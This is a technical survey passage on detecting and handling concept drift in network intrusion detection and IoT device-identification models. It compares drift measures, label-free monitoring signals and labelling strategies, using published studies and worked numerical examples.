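*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports the largest drift measurement in the intrusion detection studies covered so far. It compared the 45 features shared by CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019. Thirty-six features had a PSI of 0.25 or more, two were between 0.10 and 0.25, and seven were below 0.10. The paper used PSI only to count and rank features, because PSI grows without limit when distributions barely overlap. KS, which cannot exceed 1, gave similar results. It was at least 0.10 for 37 features and at least 0.20 for 33. The features that moved most, mainly packet lengths, times between packets and packet rates, had KS values between 0.76 and 0.79.

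These figures partly reflect a changed mix of classes. The benign share fell from about 38% to 3%, which by itself could move the pooled distribution by a KS distance of at most 0.35. Values near 0.79 must therefore also reflect changes within the benign or attack traffic, while some of the smaller values could come from the mix alone. The two datasets also differ in network and attacks, so the figures do not measure a year of ageing.

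The author argues that these shifts explain why a detector trained on the older dataset did worse than chance on the newer one. The author acknowledges that the evidence is an association, because no experiment retrained the detector on stable features alone. The distances also do not explain why recalibration rescued the detector on only one of the two capture days, because comparing unlabelled features cannot measure how well a detector still ranks the flows.

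### Why distance is not harm

The Philips Hue Bridge, a hub for smart lamps, shows how a large distance can be harmless. Azizi and colleagues compared its traffic in the first week of 2022 with the training traffic from the last three months of 2021. The new flows used only some of the feature values seen in training, and several clusters of older values were absent. A measure of distance between distributions would show a clear difference, and PSI would be especially sensitive to the bins that had become empty. Yet every new value lay within a range the model had already learned for the bridge, and the model recognised the device almost perfectly. Some of the bridge's usual behaviour may not have occurred in a window as short as a week.

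Azizi and colleagues argue that it is more useful to test whether new traffic still conforms to patterns from training than whether its distribution is the same as the training distribution. They test this flow by flow, which suits monitoring a running model and catches changes that an average would hide. For example, when the model misclassified a Google Nest Mini flow as an Apple HomePod, only two of the 22 features were unusual for a HomePod, and both were counts of incoming bytes.

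The device-identification study that APNIC published in January 2025 tracked changes in traffic alongside the model's accuracy. The researchers estimated the distribution of the largest payload over the whole training period and compared it with the distribution for each later month using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap (it is about 0.17 in the worked example). The distance rose for the device whose accuracy fell in late 2022, but it also rose considerably for another device that the model still recognised, so an alarm based on distance would have been false for that second device.

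A detector can also fail when the measured distance is zero, because P(x) describes the inputs without their labels. Suppose half the flows in a small test are benign, with 149-byte messages, and half come from a bot with 131-byte messages. The vendor then shortens the benign messages to 131 bytes, and the bot's author lengthens the malicious ones to 149. The overall distribution of sizes is unchanged, so PSI, KS, Wasserstein distance and MMD are all zero, and a classifier cannot tell old traffic from new. A detector that had classified every flow correctly now misclassifies them all. The APNIC post gives an example of this kind. An exact exchange is unlikely on a real network, but an attacker who copies the sizes and timing of normal traffic produces a milder version of it.

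More often, distance measures miss harm because the attacks are rare. On the invented network with 100,000 benign flows and 10 malicious ones a day, switching all 10 attacks to a new tool would change the KS distance by at most 0.0001. The distance between two one-day windows must be about 0.006 to be significant, so around 600 flows would have to change. Distance measures therefore mainly detect changes in benign traffic.

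Even then, a harmful change in one kind of device can be hard to see in figures for the whole network. The update to the 100 smart plugs' TLS library moved 4,800 flow records a day across the detector's threshold and ruined its precision. If those records moved between adjacent bins that each held a tenth of the traffic, the PSI for the whole network would be only about 0.05, and KS could not exceed 0.048. For the plugs alone, KS would be 1. Step 4 therefore compares each type of device separately, wherever the operator knows which device sent which flow.

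### Weighting features by their importance

A feature that the model barely uses can drift a long way without affecting any verdict. Soukup and colleagues therefore calculate a total drift score

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the distance for feature i and wᵢ is its importance to the model. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the largest payload has an importance of 0.70 and a distance of 0.05, the time between packets 0.25 and 0.10, and the packet count 0.05 and 0.60. The plain average of the distances is 0.25, mostly because of the packet count. The weighted score is 0.09.

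Soukup and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted scores on the year of backbone traffic, both for a model they never updated and for one they retrained after each alarm.

| Score | Model | Drift alarms in the year | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Never updated | 335 | 0.546 |
| Weighted | Never updated | 191 | 0.546 |
| Unweighted | Retrained after alarms | 28 | 0.856 |
| Weighted | Retrained after alarms | 33 | 0.857 |

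Weighting the drift score removed 43% of the alarms for the model that was not retrained, and the researchers report that the weighted score followed F1 more closely. But when alarms triggered retraining, the weighted score led to five more retrainings than the unweighted score and almost exactly the same F1. Between some alarms, F1 declined for months while even the weighted score barely moved. The benefit is plausible but small in this test, which covers a single dataset.

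Even a weighted drift score can overstate harm. In the APNIC study, the model's most important feature drifted a lot for one device without doing harm. Drift matters only if values cross a boundary between classes. With tree models, an operator can account for this by placing the bin edges at the thresholds that the trees use most often. The plug's change from 149 to 122 bytes would then cross the edge at 140 and raise PSI, while a change from 149 to 160 would not.

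Feature importance also describes only the old model and its training data. If no attack in the capture used much upload, the upload total may have almost no weight, and the weighted score will barely change when a television starts to relay strangers' traffic. An operator looking for new behaviour needs the unweighted distances as well.

Michel and Parrend (2025), in *t-robust spaces with dynamic graphs metrics for mitigating concept drift*, used stability to choose features for detecting attacks in UGR'16, a dataset with real traffic from an Internet provider in 2016. They gave each feature a stability score between 0 and 1, based on how far it moved between consecutive windows and from earlier ones. They kept features that scored above 0.75, but only if the model had also used them enough in training. The second condition matters because a feature that never changes is perfectly stable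 but useless for detection. The source port scored 0.97 and the model had used it enough, so they kept it. They also grouped services, meaning pairs of an IP address and a port, into clusters according to which ones exchanged traffic. The number of services in a cluster scored 0.94, but they dropped this feature because the model had rarely used it.

Stable features helped but did not prevent failure. Michel and Parrend trained a model on the first two days and tested it on later traffic without updates. With the stable features, its average MCC over the test period was 60% of its initial value, compared with 38% for the original features. In the worst period, however, its MCC fell to 0.07, little better than guessing. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* explains that this can happen because the stability score measures whether a feature's distribution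 stays the same, not whether the feature still separates attacks from benign traffic.

You can learn more about whether a change is harmful from a few labels than from refining the distance. Rabanser and colleagues took the images that their classifier was most confident were new, obtained the correct labels and checked the original model's answers. This usually let them tell harmful changes from harmless ones with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as images. In one test, pictures of objects from new angles were clearly different from the old pictures, yet the model still classified them correctly. For network traffic, the same check covers only the flows that look newest, so it would miss the bot whose messages are now the size that the plug's used to be.

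## Monitoring a running detector when few labels exist

The surest way to check whether a detector still works is to label some recent flows and count its errors, but labels are scarce. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 software samples a day. On the invented network with 100,000 benign flows a day, 80 labels would cover less than one flow in a thousand.

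Other signals need no new labels but say less about errors. The table starts with the signal that needs the most.

| Signal | What it needs while the detector runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate alarm | True classes of recent flows | How often the detector is wrong |
| Confidence | The model's scores | How clearly the model prefers one class |
| Conformal test | The model's scores and a stored set of labelled flows | How unusual a flow is for its predicted class |
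| Distance in a learned representation | The numbers inside a neural network | How far flows lie from groups of older flows |
| Per-flow densities | The flow's features and predicted class, with stored densities | Which features are unusual for that class |

### Alarms based on the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, tracks the share p of labelled flows that the model has misclassified. After i labels, chance alone gives p a standard deviation of about s = √(p(1 − p)/i). In stable traffic p + s tends to fall as labels accumulate, so DDM stores the values of p and s at which their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. When p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, DDM gives a warning and starts storing new examples. When p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, it declares drift and replaces the model with one trained on the stored examples.

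Suppose a detector has made 20 errors on 1,000 labelled flows, so p is 2% and s is 0.44%. A firmware release then raises the error rate to 10%. DDM declares drift after about 120 more labels, which take a day and a half to collect at 80 labels a day. If 10,000 labelled flows had preceded the change, DDM would need about 350 more labels, because it would average the new errors over a longer record of mostly correct predictions.

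ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this dilution. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window of recent results whose length depends on how fast the data change. The documentation of a Python library, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, describes the procedure. The program cuts the window at different points and compares the averages on either side. If they differ by more than a limit, it discards everything before the cut. In the basic form, for n₀ older and n₁ newer results, the limit is

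ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The setting δ bounds the probability of a false drift alarm at each step. With 1,000 results on each side and δ = 0.002, the two error rates must differ by about 12 percentage points before the basic version reports a change. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% is far below that threshold, yet it would add 900 false alarms a day on the invented network. A refined version uses the variance of the results and detects smaller changes.

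Missed attacks are even harder to detect. If 10 flows a day are malicious and the operator labels 80 random flows a day, the sample will contain an attack about once every 125 days. An error-rate alarm based on random labels therefore tracks false alarms but can barely detect a drop in recall. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues note in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* that these alarms also require experts to label traffic in real time.

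### Signals from the model's own output

A classifier's confidence is the score of the class it chooses. In a random forest, this is usually the share of trees that vote for that class. A fall in average confidence can reveal a harmless change, as it did for Sivanathan's Philips Hue bulb. It is more dangerous when confidence stays high on a new attack. This can happen because confidence compares the known classes with one another, so every tree can vote "benign" for a flow unlike any of them.

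Some methods look for changes in how the model reaches its verdicts. Drago and colleagues measure the importance of each feature by shuffling its values among the flows in a batch and counting how many verdicts change, which requires no labels. They then compare the new importance of each leading feature with its old importance:

score = average of |new − old| / max(new, old).

If the largest payload stays at 0.40, the time between packets falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the packet count rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the three terms are 0, 0.75 and 0.50, and the score is 0.42. A statistical test on the series of scores determines when to raise an alarm. The researchers used the old NSL-KDD benchmark in their experiment and created drift by interleaving its training and test sets.

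*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) uses the running model to label new data. The method keeps only the most confident labels and trains a small auxiliary model, first on the old data and then on the newly labelled data. It recommends retraining if the auxiliary model's macro-F1 scores in the two stages differ on average by more than a set amount. The paper's two label-free methods detected drift with F1 scores of 0.80 to 1.00, up to 0.24 higher than the best of the classical alarms, which included DDM and ADWIN. The data came from wireless positioning and faulty radio links, not intrusion detection. If a detector is confidently wrong about a new attack, its confident labels will also be wrong, and the method may miss the change.

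### Conformal tests of fit to the predicted class

A conformal test asks how a flow compares with known members of the class that the model chose. It needs a nonconformity score α, which is higher for stranger flows. For a random forest this can be the share of trees that voted against the chosen class. If S is the set of scores for labelled flows of that class, the p-value of a new flow with score α* is

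p = (number of scores in S that are at least α*) / (number of scores in S).

Suppose a detector labels a flow benign, with 30 of its 100 trees voting against that label. If 8 of the 1,000 benign flows in the stored set had at least 30 trees voting against that label, the new flow's p-value is 0.008. With a threshold of 0.01 for the benign class, the system sets the flow aside because its p-value is too low.

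The Transcend framework of 2017 applied this idea to malware. It had to retrain the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their dataset. They developed faster versions. One holds out a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another splits the training data into ten parts, holds out each in turn, and accepts a prediction if most of the ten resulting models accept it.

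The detector was trained and calibrated on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. The table shows the area under time (AUT) of the F1 score for all predictions and for only those the system kept.

| Version | All predictions | Kept by conformal test | Kept by raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten parts | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

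The conformal test identified the classifier's unreliable predictions far better than the model's probabilities did. With one calibration set, the rejected predictions had an F1 of zero, so the classifier had missed all the malware among them. F1 doesn't count true negatives, so this score doesn't show how many correctly classified benign apps the test also rejected.

Reviewing rejected samples would be much harder with network traffic. The researchers set a limit of 15% on rejections during calibration, but in the test the system set aside about 26 apps a day, or nearly a fifth of the total. An analyst could review 26 apps a day, but a fifth of 100,000 daily flows would be 20,000.

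In *FIRCE*, Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026) applied conformal tests to intrusion detection on ten commercial IoT devices. They recorded a training set and a later set that added a new flooding tool. All four versions of the test scored an F1 of at least 0.9998 on the later set. One version never triggered retraining and still scored 0.9999, so the original model evidently handled the new tool well. The attacks were also mainly floods, which are among the easiest to recognise, so the experiment is weak evidence that conformal tests catch harmful drift in IoT traffic.

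The number of alarms also depended on how many flows the system evaluated at a time. On the same traffic, it recalibrated 172 times when it evaluated one flow at a time, eight times with groups of 100, and twice when a controller adjusted the group size. The F1 score stayed above 0.997 throughout. An operator therefore can't use the number of alarms to measure how much the network has changed.

A conformal test also depends on its nonconformity score. Barrett and colleagues used one minus the model's probability for the chosen class, so their test amounts to a separate confidence limit for each class. If all 100 trees classify an unfamiliar bot as benign, its p-value is 1, the highest possible, so the test does not flag it.

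### Distances in a learned representation

A neural network turns a flow's features into a shorter list of numbers before it reaches a verdict. DriftXpert, which Zha and colleagues described in 2026, looks for change in these numbers. It detects attacks on business networks and has no IoT data. The part of the network that produces the list, called the encoder, converts 50 flow features into 32 numbers. The drift check has five steps:

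1. Freeze the encoder and use it to convert a window of older traffic.
2. Sort the converted flows into clusters with K-means, which places each cluster's centre so that the flows lie as close to it as possible. The researchers recommend one to three clusters per class.
3. Measure each flow's squared distance to its cluster's centre, and set a limit at the mean distance plus α standard deviations.
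4. Convert the recent traffic with the same encoder and find the share of flows beyond the limit.
5. Divide this share by the share in the older traffic. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio above a chosen threshold triggers an update.

The operator has to keep only the centres, the limit and the old share, not the old traffic. This helps where privacy rules forbid storing traffic for long.

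In the cluster that had changed most in a large company's traffic in early 2026, 1,926 of 10,326 recent flows were outliers (18.7%), compared with 39 of 4,265 older ones (0.9%), a ratio of 20.4. This ratio can be unstable when the older share is tiny. In one test on public data, it was 297 because only one of 2,696 older flows was an outlier, and a second outlier would have halved it.

The choice of α also favours large ratios. In the company test, Zha and colleagues set α to 3.5, the value at which the ratio peaked. They say this choice relies only on historical data, but the ratio includes the recent flows, so picking its peak makes the drift look as large as possible. An operator could instead choose α by comparing two ordinary windows from a period when the detector was known to work.

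The method is much weaker at identifying which individual flows have drifted. When only part of the traffic changed, macro-recall was 0.84, but macro-precision, the average of the precision for drifted and unchanged flows, was only 0.50. The researchers attribute the low value to the rarity of drifted flows. If drifted flows were rare, nearly all flows that the method called unchanged must have been unchanged, giving a precision close to 1. The precision for drifted flows must then have been near zero, so almost every flow that the method flagged was a false alarm.

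The encoder can also hide a change, because it learned to keep whatever separated the old attacks from benign traffic. If upload totals did not help with that, a television that starts relaying strangers' traffic may look the same in the 32 numbers as before.

### A density for each feature and class

Azizi and colleagues work with the original features instead, so that each alarm comes with an explanation. Their detector of unusual flows accompanies the device-identification model that they followed for two years, and no attacks were involved. It works as follows:

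1. For each of the 21 device types and 22 features, estimate a density, a smooth curve that shows how common each value was in the labelled training traffic. This gives 462 densities.
2. For each density, find the threshold below which the total probability is at most ε, which the researchers set to 0.01. Values in that low-density region count as unusual.
3. When a new flow arrives, let the random forest name a device type.
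4. Compare all 22 values with the densities for that type, and flag the flow if any of them is unusual.

Packet counts and times cannot be negative, but an ordinary smoothing method produced a density with 24% of its probability below zero for the average time between an Apple HomePod's packets. The researchers therefore smoothed the logarithms of the values. Zero has no logarithm, so they treated zeros as a separate spike in the 272 densities that needed one.

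An invented example shows how the threshold works. The table gives the largest payload in a smart-home hub's flows, with bins of equal width.

| Largest payload | Share of training flows | Running total, rarest bin first | Unusual at ε = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–299 bytes | 0.550 | 1.000 | No |
| 300–599 bytes | 0.004 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 600–899 bytes | 0.005 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 900–1,199 bytes | 0.041 | 0.050 | No |
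| 1,200–1,499 bytes | 0.400 | 0.450 | No |

The two rarest bins together hold 0.9% of the flows, and adding the next would exceed 1%. A flow with a largest payload of 600 bytes is therefore unusual, but a simple range check would have missed it because 600 lies between the smallest and largest values seen in training.

With 22 features, small error rates add up. If each feature of an unchanged flow has a 1% chance of falling in the unusual region and the features are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

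1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20.

About a fifth of unchanged flows would then be flagged. The next table compares this estimate, for three values of ε, with the results from 2022 and 2023, when the researchers updated neither the model nor the densities. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two preceding columns, and random flagging would score 0.5.

| ε | Unchanged flows flagged, if features are independent | Misclassified flows flagged | Correctly classified flows left unflagged | Balanced accuracy |
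|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

At ε = 0.01 the detector caught 77% of the model's errors but also flagged 51% of the flows the model had classified correctly. If the model misclassified 5% of a week's flows, only about 7% of the flagged flows would be misclassified. The detector is therefore too imprecise to judge single flows, and Azizi and colleagues mainly use the share of flagged flows to decide how much traffic to label.

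The estimate for independent features explains only part of the false flags. At ε = 0.001 it predicts 2%, but the detector flagged 42% of correctly identified flows, so most of these flags must come from real changes that did not cause misidentification. At ε = 0.1 it predicts 90%, but the detector flagged 74%, which suggests that the features are not independent. Byte and packet counts, for example, tend to rise together.

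The share of correctly classified flows left unflagged was 0.71 in the first six months and then fell, while the share of errors caught stayed fairly steady. The feature densities go out of date, as the model does. They also describe one feature at a time, so a flow that combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way is not flagged.

### What the Wansview camera's flags explain

Azizi and colleagues found that correct flags repeated the same combinations of unusual features more often than false flags did, while the number of unusual features did not differ consistently between the two. An operator can therefore group flags by device and combination, and look first at the groups that keep recurring.

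The Wansview camera's flags formed two such groups. Packet sizes were unusual when the model misclassified the camera as an Apple HomePod, and byte counts were unusual when it later misclassified the camera as an Amazon Echo Dot. The researchers conclude that the same device can change in different ways over time. But even an identical flow could have an unusual packet size for a HomePod and an unusual byte count for an Echo Dot.

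An operator should compare the camera's flows with densities estimated from its earlier traffic to learn what had changed in the camera. This is possible wherever the router records which device sent each flow.

An intrusion detector also needs a separate benign density for each device. A single "benign" class for a whole house would include televisions, plugs and phones, and almost any value would be normal for one of them. With separate densities, an unusual upload from a plug would stand out. Azizi and colleagues did not test this on attacks.

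### The same three events seen by each signal

The signals fail in different ways, so the best choice depends on which change an operator fears most. The next table applies them to three invented events. In the first, a TLS update shrinks the smart plugs' messages from 149 bytes to 122 and produces 4,800 false alarms a day. In the second, the same update shrinks another plug's messages from 213 bytes to 182, and the detector's verdicts stay correct. In the third, a television relays strangers' web traffic in flows that each look ordinary. Each device has its own density for benign traffic.

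| Signal | Harmful plug update | Harmless plug update | Relaying television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms a day | Rises from 100 to 4,900 | No change | No change |
| Errors among 80 random labels a day | About four a day | No change | Few or none |
| Confidence, or a conformal test based on tree votes | No change | No change | No change |
| Distance in a learned representation | May rise | May rise | Probably no change |
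| Per-flow densities | Many flags | Many flags | Few or no flags |

Counting alarms takes no extra work and is enough to find the harmful update. Model confidence doesn't show it, because trees that split between the bot's 131 bytes and the plug's old 149 all classify a 122-byte message as malicious. The densities do show it, because 122 bytes is unusual for the bot class the model predicted, but they change just as much after the harmless update, as window-level distances would. None of these signals reliably detects the television, which requires daily totals per device.

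### Firmware update or intrusion

Signals that work without labels measure how unfamiliar traffic is, but unfamiliar traffic may be harmless. Agate, De Paola and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing IoT Network Security with Concept Drift-Aware Unsupervised Threat Detection* that drift in IoT traffic can come from new malware or from a change in the devices' benign traffic. Zha and colleagues list among their threats an adversary who exploits this ambiguity by making malicious traffic imitate a harmless change.

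The operator needs evidence from outside the flow records to tell the two apart.

| Check | Suggests an update | Suggests an intrusion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's release notes and the version in the app | A release shortly before the change, and a new version number | No release and the same version | Vendors may publish late or not at all, and a change on the server needs no release |
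| Other units of the same model | Most change in the same features over days or weeks | One unit changes alone | Staged updates reach a few units first, and a botnet can infect every vulnerable unit |
| Destinations | The vendor's usual domain names | Unknown domains or many unrelated websites | Attackers can rent servers from the same cloud provider, and some cameras contact arbitrary addresses |

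The checks give much stronger evidence together than alone. Suppose nine of twelve identical cameras start sending a smaller first packet within the same week, the app shows a new version, and the cameras still contact only the vendor's domains. An update is by far the most likely explanation. If the nine cameras also begin to contact hundreds of unrelated addresses, the fact that so many changed together suggests a botnet instead. An owner with a single camera cannot compare units and has to rely more on the other two checks.

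Even if all three answers are reassuring, the update could be malicious. An attacker who has taken over the vendor's update system could deliver malware as an official release, to every unit, from the usual domain. Traffic after the update is still worth checking, especially for uploads and connections that the device has no reason to make.

While the cause of the flagged traffic is unknown, the operator can restrict the device to the servers it used before and record its packets. This limits the damage from an infection without switching off a camera that may only have received new firmware. The operator should also keep the flagged flows out of the training data.

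### Why automatic acceptance is unsafe

Some systems skip these checks and learn directly from new data. Agate and colleagues built an attack detector for IoT-23 that tests each batch of flows for changes in the features. If it finds a change, it searches up to five stored models for one whose confidence on the new batch is similar to its confidence on its own training data. If none fits, it trains a new anomaly detector on the latest batch without labels.

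This works only if attacks are rare in that batch, which the researchers assume. In the dataset for their main comparison, 2.5% of the 5,075 flows were malicious. Their best configuration used batches of 100 flows. One infected Raspberry Pi in IoT-23 produced about 5,000 flows a second, enough to fill a batch in a fiftieth of a second. The features would shift sharply, and probably no stored model would fit. The system would then train a new model on the infected machine's traffic and treat the flood as normal.

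Errors can also build up slowly. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that labels new apps by a vote of its five models and updates the models with those labels. Its performance stayed stable for most of the two test years, then fell in the last four months. The researchers blame the system's own poor labels, which made the models worse and in turn led to worse labels.

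An attacker can cause the same result on purpose. Suppose an anomaly detector allows a television to upload up to 1.5 times its typical daily amount, and recalculates the typical amount each week from the traffic it has accepted. The television starts at 0.06 gigabytes a day. If malware raises the upload by 40% a week, the upload never crosses the limit, and it reaches 1.2 gigabytes a day after nine weeks. A fixed limit of 0.09 gigabytes would have triggered an alarm in the second week.

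A fixed limit also becomes outdated, as the growing number of false flags from Azizi and colleagues' frozen detector shows. Operators eventually have to update the reference, and a person should confirm the cause of a change before adding the new traffic to it.

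## Choosing which new traffic to label

Someone has to confirm the true class of new traffic before a model can safely learn from it. This takes time, so people can check only a share of the traffic, called the labelling budget. An operator has to decide how much traffic to label each week and which flows to pick. The most detailed experiments on both decisions concern device identification. In them, random sampling did better than picking unusual flows, though rare attacks may need a different approach.

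### Where labels come from

In device identification, the label is the device's make and model. Where a router records which device sent each flow, an inventory of the household's or company's devices supplies the label with little extra work. An Internet provider usually sees one address for a whole home, so it has to ask its customers for labels. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021), a survey of labelling methods, describes how IoT Inspector collected device traffic and labels from home users.

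Labels for attacks are much harder to get. According to Guerra and colleagues, the most widely accepted approach is to run attacks in a controlled network, where researchers record when each attack starts and stops and label the traffic in between as malicious. An operator cannot do this with real intruders. Labels can also come from an existing security tool, but they will miss any attack the tool misses. Experts therefore still do much of the labelling by hand.

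Analysts take anything from half a minute to several hours per item:

- In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts needed about 10 minutes to label 20 redacted emails.
- First-tier analysts in security operations centres spend about 10 minutes on an alert, and second-tier analysts up to two hours, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019).

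Waiting for labels can take longer than labelling. In the email study *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), ten rounds of labelling took several weeks, even when a round contained only a handful of items. Some of the analysts were little more accurate than chance.

Other labels depend on information published outside the network after the traffic was recorded. A vendor may publish release notes two weeks after an update, or a security agency may list a botnet's servers months after the first infections. The operator can then label the old flows correctly if somebody kept the records.

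### Labelling everything, or only what looks unusual

Azizi and colleagues kept their device-identification model accurate by retraining it weekly on every new flow, but this took about 3.4 million labels over two years. A team that labels 80 items a day would need more than a year to label one week's traffic.

They then tried to label less by using their drift detector, which flags flows with unusual values for the predicted device type. In one version of the experiment, they labelled the flagged flows and retrained on those. In another, they labelled as many randomly chosen flows each week as the detector had flagged. The table shows the average weekly macro-F1 and the number of labels needed.

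| Flows labelled | Share of all flows | Labels per week | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the drift detector flagged | 2.66% | about 870 | 0.917 |
| Random flows, as many as it flagged | 10.15% | about 3,300 | 0.965 |

Random sampling used nearly four times as many labels, so the choice of flows alone does not explain the gap of 0.048. The totals differ because each version also updated the drift detector with its own labels. After learning from flagged flows, the detector flagged fewer and fewer flows, until there were few or none left to label. Azizi and colleagues did not compare flagged flows with a random sample of the same size.

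Their other results suggest that random sampling would still have scored higher. With only 0.1% of flows labelled at random, the model averaged 0.897. If the score rose by equal steps for each tenfold increase in labels, a random sample of 2.66% would reach about 0.945, well above the 0.917 for flagged flows. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points and the true shape of the curve is unknown.

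### The Google Nest Mini in July 2022

Retraining on flagged flows can mislead a model. In the week beginning 30 July 2022, the F1 score for the Google Nest Mini fell to 0.446. The researchers labelled the flagged flows from that week and retrained the model, but the next week's score was lower, at 0.389.

Azizi and colleagues compared the misclassified flows with the flows the drift detector had flagged. The speaker's new traffic fell into several groups, and the flagged flows came from only some of them. A random sample from the same week covered the new behaviour much more broadly.

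Such a gap is likely because the drift detector flags only flows that look unusual. Suppose half of a speaker's new flows have byte counts that are unusual for an Apple HomePod, and the other half match HomePod traffic in every feature. The model wrongly labels all of them "HomePod". The drift detector flags only the first half, so only those flows get a correct label, and retraining may not help with the second half. Once the detector has learned from the first half, it may flag hardly anything, which would look like a recovery even if the model still mislabels the second half. A random sample would include both halves in proportion to their traffic.

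### What a cap of 0.1% means

Few operators could label even 870 flows a week, so Azizi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a cap of 0.1% of each week's flows. They tested six strategies:

| Strategy | Share labelled | Labels per week | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flows, always at the cap | 0.1% | 32 | 0.897 |
| Random flows, at a random rate below the cap | 0.050% | 16 | 0.880 |
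| Random flows, at a rate scaled to drift | 0.083% | 27 | 0.893 |
| Random flows, at a rate scaled to low confidence | 0.087% | 28 | 0.894 |
| Flows with the lowest confidence | 0.1% | 32 | 0.885 |
| Lowest confidence within each predicted device type | 0.123% | 40 | 0.891 |

Random sampling and picking the lowest-confidence flows are the most directly comparable strategies because both used 0.1%. Random sampling scored 0.0125 higher, about three times the standard deviation between repeated random draws (0.0042). Picking the lowest-confidence flows within each predicted type helped somewhat, but it exceeded the cap and still did not beat random sampling.

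The drift-scaled strategy varies the number of labels and leaves the choice of flows to chance. If C is the cap, Δ this week's share of flagged flows and Δ_max the highest share so far, the labelling rate is

rate = C · Δ / Δ_max.

If the highest share so far is 40% and this week's is 20%, the operator labels 0.05% of the flows. Over the two years, this reduced the number of labels by about 17% and lowered macro-F1 by 0.004, which was less than the variation between random draws.

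Azizi and colleagues conclude that a drift signal is better for deciding how many flows to label than for deciding which ones. Their evidence for the second part is stronger. For the first, they compare the drift-scaled rate, which labelled 0.083% of flows, with a random rate that labelled only 0.050%. Linear interpolation between the results at 0.050% and 0.1% gives about 0.891 for random sampling at 0.083%, almost the same as the 0.893 for the drift-scaled rate. The drift signal may therefore have added little beyond the extra labels. Comparing it with a constant rate of 0.083% would settle the question.

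The cap amounts to about 32 flows a week for 21 device types, or one and a half per type. That is about 140 a month, within the range of 50 to 250 monthly labels that *SEED* (2026) uses to test malware detectors. Labelling 32 flows would take 17 minutes at the email analysts' pace, or more than five hours at 10 minutes each. If half of those flows also needed a two-hour investigation, the total would be 37 hours, close to a full-time job.

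A device that rarely communicates can go unlabelled for a long time. If it produces 1% of the flows, a weekly random sample of 32 flows will miss it in 72% of weeks. An operator who knows which device sent each flow should therefore reserve a few labels for each device type.

The same percentage also means more labelling on a busier network. On the invented network with 100,000 benign flows a day, a budget of 0.1% means 100 labels a day, more than the 80 an average company can manage.

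### Selective labelling for attack detection

Researchers have reported large gains in attack detection from small numbers of carefully chosen labels. Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024) built Mateen, a system that updates autoencoders trained only on benign traffic. It examined traffic in batches of 50,000 flows. If a KS test found that the distribution of reconstruction errors had changed, analysts labelled 1% of the batch, or 500 flows, and the system learned from the benign ones. Updating raised macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.88 on CICIDS2017, which contains office traffic, and from 0.28 to 0.92 on Kitsune, an IoT dataset.

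The Kitsune result provides little evidence about ageing because the dataset consists of separate recordings, each from a different environment, and the model trained on only the first. Most of the initial failure probably comes from the change of environment.

Mateen sorts the batch by rebuilding error and divides it into small groups along that order. It picks some flows from each group that resemble many others and some that differ from the rest, so the labels cover the full range from familiar to unusual traffic. When Alotaibi and Maffeis labelled only the flows with the highest errors and left the rest of the system unchanged, macro-F1 on CICIDS2017 was 0.69, worse than never updating. Most of the high-error flows were attacks, so the model learned little from them about how benign traffic had changed.

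As in the Nest Mini case, the labels had to cover the new benign behaviour broadly. Alotaibi and Maffeis did not compare their selection method with plain random sampling, so it is unknown whether their method would have done better.

The KS test also did not save any labels. In a run on CICIDS2017 with 250 labels per batch and no delay, it found a change in all 29 test batches, so the run used the full 7,250 labels. This can easily happen with samples this large.

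They also tested late and wrong labels, which are common in human review. When each update took ten further batches to arrive, analysts labelled only 750 flows in the whole CICIDS2017 test. Mateen's AUC fell, but it stayed above that of the model without updates. It also stayed above that model's when the researchers reversed half of the labels. On the invented network, ten batches would take five days, much less than the weeks or months that outside confirmation can take.

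Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a neural network on the 2017 office dataset and tested it on the larger 2018 successor. Without new labels, the model's F1 was 0.61. Their system, NetGuard, fits one statistical model to the old traffic and another to the new, then selects for labelling the flows that are common in the new traffic but would have been rare in the old. Labelling 1% of the new flows this way raised F1 to 0.82. Adding artificial examples of rare attacks, which a generative model produced from the labelled ones, raised it to 0.86. Labelling all the new flows gave 0.93.

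The two datasets come from different test networks, so part of the gain comes from adapting to a new network. The researchers also trained a tree-based model on July traffic from UGR'16, a dataset from a Spanish Internet provider, and tested it on August traffic. F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.99 with 1% of the flows labelled.

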